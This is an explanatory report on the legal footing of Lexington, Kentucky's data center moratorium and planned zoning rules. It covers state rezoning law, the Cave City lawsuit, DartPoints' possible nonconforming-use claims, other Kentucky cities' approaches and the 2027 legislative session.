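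Under section 100.213 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS), the council can approve a rezoning only if the new zoning agrees with the Comprehensive Plan, or if the city finds either that the existing zoning is inappropriate and the new zoning appropriate, or that major changes the plan did not anticipate have altered the area's basic character. Planning staff said in July that large data centers fit poorly with the plan's goals for jobs and land use. Unless the city amends the plan, a company proposing a large data center would start at a disadvantage.

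The council has more freedom to reject a rezoning, because the statute doesn't require it to approve every one that agrees with the plan. But its decision can't be arbitrary. In *American Beauty Homes* (1964), Kentucky's highest court said judges should check whether officials stayed within their powers, followed fair procedures and had substantial evidence. A council that rejected a quiet 5-megawatt data center solely because the hearing was crowded would have a weak case in court.

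A company might also claim that some members had already made up their minds, citing Emma Curtis's June remark about killing data centers. The remark alone probably wouldn't overturn a vote. In *Hilltop Basic Resources v. County of Boone* (2005), the Kentucky Supreme Court held local officials to a looser standard of impartiality than judges. It upheld the denial of a mining company's rezoning request even though officials had earlier made statements against it.

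If a data center closed on land zoned only for data centers, the site could not become a warehouse or an office without another rezoning. The Planning Commission could avoid this by allowing a few ordinary industrial uses in the zone.

### The Planning Commission's assignment

The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government's summary of the October referral mentions only a "data center zone" and doesn't list topics to study. To write the zone's rules, the Commission will at least have to define a data center, decide whether small ones also need a rezoning, and choose which of the August limits to keep. It will also have to decide how to treat any data centers already operating in the county.

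If the 60 days began with the council's vote on October 22, the Commission's recommendation is due by December 21, 2026. The council can agree to more time and has good reason to, since its own deadline is ten months later and commissioners complained in July about being rushed. The council would need the recommendation by about the end of September 2027 to hold two readings at separate meetings and finish by October 31.

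The city updated its data center page on November 5 but posted no new draft or hearing date. There was no sign of a further step by early December.

### The city's authority for a moratorium

KRS Chapter 100, the state's planning and zoning law, has no general section on moratoriums. Lexington therefore has to rely on its broad power to pass local laws for public health, safety and welfare. The Kentucky Supreme Court upheld the city's smoking ban under that power in 2004.

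Under KRS 67A.070, a Lexington ordinance conflicts with state law if it authorizes something a statute expressly prohibits, or if the legislature has already enacted a "comprehensive scheme" on the same subject. The Kentucky Supreme Court struck down Louisville's minimum wage in 2016 on similar grounds, because the state already had a detailed wage law. A developer could argue that KRS Chapter 100 is just as detailed about zoning, and that a council can't suspend zoning rights without following the chapter's procedures.

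The city's best answer is that requiring a moratorium to go through the same steps as a zoning text amendment would, in practice, give developers weeks to apply under the rules the city was trying to replace.

### The Cave City lawsuit

In Barren County, about 100 miles southwest of Lexington, a developer is arguing for full procedures. It wants to build a $4.8 billion data center campus near the entrance to Mammoth Cave National Park, according to Techstrong IT's *AI developer sues Kentucky town that tried to stop data center project*. The campus would use 1.2 gigawatts, about 17 times as much power as DartPoints' long-term plan.

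Kentucky Industrial Alliance's *Verified Complaint and Petition for Declaratory Judgment* (2026) gives the developer's account of how Cave City adopted its moratorium:

1. On April 30, the joint planning commission for Barren County and its cities recommended allowing data centers on heavy industrial land. Each would have to be able to produce at least half of its own electricity.
2. On May 11, the company submitted an application for 381 acres. That evening, the city council rejected the proposed rules and voted 4 to 1 for a moratorium instead.
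3. The council held the first official reading on May 18 and passed the moratorium on May 20, nine days after a member first proposed it.

The company's complaint, filed on June 8, argues that the moratorium amounted to a change to the zoning text and was void because the council adopted it without notice, a planning commission hearing or a recommendation. It also says the moratorium was arbitrary because the council made no clear findings about why it was needed and did not tie its length to work on new rules. The company says the rushed process denied it a fair hearing.

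The remaining claim concerns vested rights, which let a developer finish a project under the old rules after committing enough to it. The company spent $2 million on another 75.8 acres and $2,655 on filing fees. It asked the court to strike down the moratorium or, failing that, to order the planning commission to consider the project under the earlier ordinances.

Cave City replied that there was no valid application to protect because the company had submitted a two-page form without the development plan or engineering drawings, according to Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The city also argued that buying land, signing an option agreement and paying fees do not create vested rights. The company's complaint cites a May 13 letter from the planning director accepting the application, so the court may have to decide whether officials can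 accept an application and later call it incomplete.

Wilson reported that two electric cooperatives said nobody had filed an application with them for a data center project in Barren County, which also makes the project look less advanced.

The Kentucky League of Cities defends Cave City's moratorium in *Cities Vary Responses to Data Center Interest* (2026). The League argues that cities need time to write rules for land uses they did not foresee, and it is helping to pay for the city's defense.

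The court may not settle that question soon. On June 30, the company filed a second lawsuit to void the city's 2024 annexation of the site (Wilson, 2026, *Second lawsuit seeks to void Cave City annexation*). The company argues that a cemetery inside the site had a different owner, who never consented. On August 24, the parties agreed to combine the cases and take up the annexation first (Brown, 2026, *Industrial Alliance lawsuits against Cave City consolidated*). If the land was never legally in Cave City, the moratorium doesn't apply to it, and the judge would not need to decide whether the moratorium was valid.

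The company's request for a preliminary injunction was still pending in August. The next court date, November 23, was for routine motions, and Judge John T. Alexander did not plan a major hearing that day. A ruling on the moratorium before 2027 therefore seems unlikely. A Barren County trial court's ruling would not bind Fayette County judges, but a published appeals court decision would.

### What the lawsuit could mean for Lexington

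Lexington is vulnerable to the claim about procedure. Its council adopted the June moratorium on the day a member introduced it, without a Planning Commission hearing or recommendation on the moratorium. The October 6 hearing let residents and companies speak before the extension, but the council held it, not the Commission.

On the other claims, Lexington is in a stronger position than Cave City. Its council gave reasons for the moratorium and ordered new zoning rules on the same day, and the Planning Commission produced a draft within two months. Council member Liz Sheehan told LEX 18 that DartPoints had submitted nothing to the city when the moratorium began.

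Lexington has also depended less on its moratorium since October 22, when the council deleted the old data processing entry from six zones, as Czar reported. If a court struck down the moratorium, a company would have to challenge the deletion too, which would be harder because the Commission had held a hearing in July on a draft that included the deletion. The company could still argue that the council adopted only one part of the draft and should have sent that part back for a new recommendation.

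A recent Tennessee case favors cities, though it does not decide Kentucky law. Akers reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* that in October a federal court largely dismissed a developer's lawsuit over Nashville's moratorium on data center permits. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, apparently about the same ruling, reports that the developer was inconsistent about which property interest it claimed. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer could refile.

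### How long a moratorium may last

Chapter 100 sets a time limit on only one kind of temporary control. KRS 100.201 lets local governments adopt interim land use regulations for up to 12 months while a planning commission completes a comprehensive plan. Lexington already has a plan, so the limit probably doesn't apply directly. But Lexington's moratorium will last almost 17 months, and a developer could argue that the 12-month limit shows how long the legislature thought a temporary restriction should last.

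The US Constitution does not set a fixed limit either. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered moratoriums that had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The landowners claimed that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation. The court refused to treat every moratorium as a taking and told judges to weigh the circumstances, including the length of the delay and the owner's reasonable expectations. It suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

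Lexington's moratorium passed that mark with the October extension. The city can point out that owners may still use their land for anything else the zoning allows, whereas the Tahoe landowners could build almost nothing. The city's progress on new rules would also matter, and a second extension in October 2027 without a new draft would be much harder to defend.

### Excluding data centers from the county

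It is less clear whether Lexington could ban data centers permanently. Pennsylvania's courts generally require a municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere, but Chapter 100 has no such general rule. It does protect some uses by name, such as certain care homes for people with disabilities, which residential zones must accept. The legislature has not given data centers similar protection.

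A complete ban would still need a reason, because Section 2 of the Kentucky Constitution forbids "absolute and arbitrary power" over people's property. Lexington could justify excluding very large data centers with evidence about noise, diesel storage and the strain on the power grid. Excluding small ones would be harder to justify, because the city's planning staff had said that older data processing centers worked much like offices, according to LEX 18.

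The risk has worried officials in Winchester, about 20 miles east of Lexington. The planning commission's attorney, Robert L. Gullette Jr., advised that having no zone for data centers put future applications in "troubling legal waters", according to WinCity Voices' *Winchester pauses data centers amid zoning concerns*. The city then adopted a one-year moratorium.

Lexington created a similar gap when it deleted its old entry, although it asked for a new zone at the same time. A data center zone would largely answer the objection if companies had a realistic chance of using it. If the council adopted the zone but refused every application, a developer could argue that the zone was effectively a ban.

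### Existing uses and the former Lexmark building

Under Kentucky law (KRS 100.253), a lawful use that exists when a new zoning rule takes effect may continue as a "nonconforming use" even if the rule forbids it. The Board of Adjustment can't let that use expand "beyond the scope and area of its operation" at the time the rule took effect.

If the Lexmark campus is in one of the six zones, the relevant date is probably October 22. It is unclear when computers last ran there on a commercial scale, and the answer could decide the case.

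DartPoints could argue that the property never stopped being a data center. The raised floors and the substation remained in place, and the company bought the property to use them. Abandoning a use normally requires some sign that the owner meant to give it up, and a few empty months between owners would be weak evidence of that. The company could also argue that the time since June 9 shouldn't count against it, because the city had blocked the permits it needed to operate.

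The city could reply that the law protects only an existing use, so a building designed as a data center would not qualify if nobody was running one there on October 22. DartPoints had owned the campus for more than three weeks before the moratorium without applying for anything.

Even if the company won that argument, the size of the operation would remain in dispute. DartPoints could say that the renovation its lawyer described in July, which would put newer computers in the same rooms, is ordinary modernization. The city could say that the company's long-term plan, which would add cooling equipment and generators, goes beyond the earlier scope.

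The company's claim looks reasonable for reopening the old space at its earlier capacity, if the company can show recent use, but it looks weak for 70 megawatts. Kentucky Utilities' meter records would be useful evidence for both sides because they would show when the computers last ran and how much power the site used.

DartPoints could also claim a vested right to its new project, based on the $29 million purchase. Kentucky courts consider how much an owner has committed in reliance on the old rules, and $29 million is a large sum. But DartPoints spent most of it on land and buildings that have other uses, and it had no permit. Cave City is making a similar argument against its developer.

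DartPoints does not appear to have sued Lexington or filed an appeal. It may be waiting for the new zone, or it may not want to sue a city whose approval it needs. A judge might also tell the company to apply first. If officials refused to recognize an existing use, DartPoints could appeal to the Board of Adjustment and then to Fayette Circuit Court.

### What other Kentucky governments chose

Many Kentucky governments have paused data centers, but they have chosen different lengths and different rules.

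| City | Moratorium | Approach to large data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexington | Until October 31, 2027 | None allowed until a new zone exists |
| Louisville | Tabled in early June, but later reported as passed | June draft would ban those over 500,000 square feet |
| Georgetown | Until June 30, 2027 | Considering a ban on hyperscale centers |
| London | Until September 30, 2028, with a possible extra year | Studying the effects |
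| Bowling Green | Rejected | Allowed in industrial zones under strict rules |

Louisville's June draft would also limit data centers over 250,000 square feet to industrial areas, according to Niemeyer. Its overall size limit is more than 12 times the 40,000 square feet in Lexington's August draft. In March, Louisville's planning commission approved a 1.6 million-square-foot data center, more than three times what the June draft would allow. A Louisville committee tabled a moratorium in early June, but KLC listed the city among the places with one by June 30, so Louisville may have adopted one in between.

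Georgetown, just north of Lexington, voted unanimously in October to extend its moratorium (Czar 2026, *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers*). A month earlier, the Scott County planning commission had drafted rules that would allow hyperscale data centers in heavy industrial areas, and more than 100 residents turned out to voice concerns (Hogsten 2026, *Scott County planning commission drafts data center ordinance amid community pushback*). Georgetown's extension ends four months before Lexington's, so Lexington's planners may be able to draw on Georgetown's final rules.

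London's council voted 5 to 1 for a two-year moratorium and let the planning commission extend it by up to a year, LEX 18 reported. If the commission adds the full year, the moratorium would last longer than those in *Tahoe-Sierra*. The longer period gives London more time to study data centers but also increases its legal risk.

Bowling Green rejected a moratorium, according to WEKU, and adopted permanent rules on June 16. Data centers are a permitted use on heavy industrial land and need a conditional use permit on light industrial land. As KLC describes the rules, data center structures and power lines must be at least 1,500 feet from homes, schools, religious institutions, hospitals and nursing homes. Exhaust stacks must be 2,000 feet from residential property. Companies may test generators only on weekday afternoons, and utilities must confirm in writing that serving a data center would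 not harm other customers.

This approach avoids a lawsuit over a moratorium, and developers know which standards they have to meet. But Bowling Green also prohibits waste heat from raising the air temperature above natural conditions, measured four feet off the ground. Almost any data center would warm the air slightly, so a strict reading of the rule could amount to a ban, as could Lexington's proposed 30-decibel noise limit. Lexington could borrow the utility confirmation and the limits on generator testing without copying the heat rule.

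Lexington has one advantage over many of these places because its merged city-county government avoids two problems within Fayette County. In Simpson County, city and county officials are fighting over who may regulate a proposed data center in Franklin, according to KET's *Data Centers*, a July program on the state's public television network. A Winchester resident warned that developers could avoid that city's moratorium by building just outside the city limits.

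### State legislation and the 2027 session

The General Assembly could override any of these local rules, because Kentucky's cities and counties get their zoning powers from state law. It could require every county to allow data centers somewhere, limit the length of moratoriums or give a state board the final decision on large projects. The main bill of 2026 did none of these.

That bill, House Bill 593, dealt mostly with electricity costs. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Bray, told KET that under the bill a data center could have brought its own power generation, paid in advance for the generation it needed, or bought power on the open market. Each option was meant to keep other customers from paying if the data center used less power than expected. KET reported that the bill never left committee, but Bray said it cleared a House committee unanimously and went to the Senate in March, which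 fits WKU Public Radio's account.

A new version could still affect Lexington's zone. If state law encouraged companies to generate their own power, an applicant might propose gas turbines that run all day beside the data center, but the August draft treated generators mainly as backup equipment. The Planning Commission could decide now whether the zone allows a power plant and, if so, how far it must be from homes.

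Kentucky Utilities and its sister company LG&E support protecting other customers, but they oppose a single rule for every utility. John Bevington, a vice president of the two companies, told KET that their special rate for very large customers already protected other customers. Byron Gary, an attorney with the Kentucky Resources Council, replied that customers could still pay for new plants if the companies' forecasts of data center demand were wrong.

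Legislators heard from the public about data centers again on October 1 in Frankfort, according to *Clock is ticking on Lexington's data center debate* (James, 2026). Moore, who supported Bray's bill, wants the 2027 legislation to cover transparency and local control as well as electric rates. Moore told KET that companies could keep trade secrets, such as an unusual rack design, but that communities should know how much land and water a project needs and how much heat and noise it would produce.

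Other legislators may put more weight on growth. Bray called AI probably the most important national security issue of the time, and State Senator Greg Elkins of Winchester said of data centers, "You can't stop them," WinCity Voices reported. Neither proposed overriding local zoning, but both arguments could support a bill to do so.

The legislature's 2027 session begins on January 5 and must end by March 30. Most new Kentucky laws take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, so a law passed in that session could apply by the end of June, four months before Lexington's moratorium expires. The Planning Commission may therefore want to wait until the session ends before settling the details of the zone.
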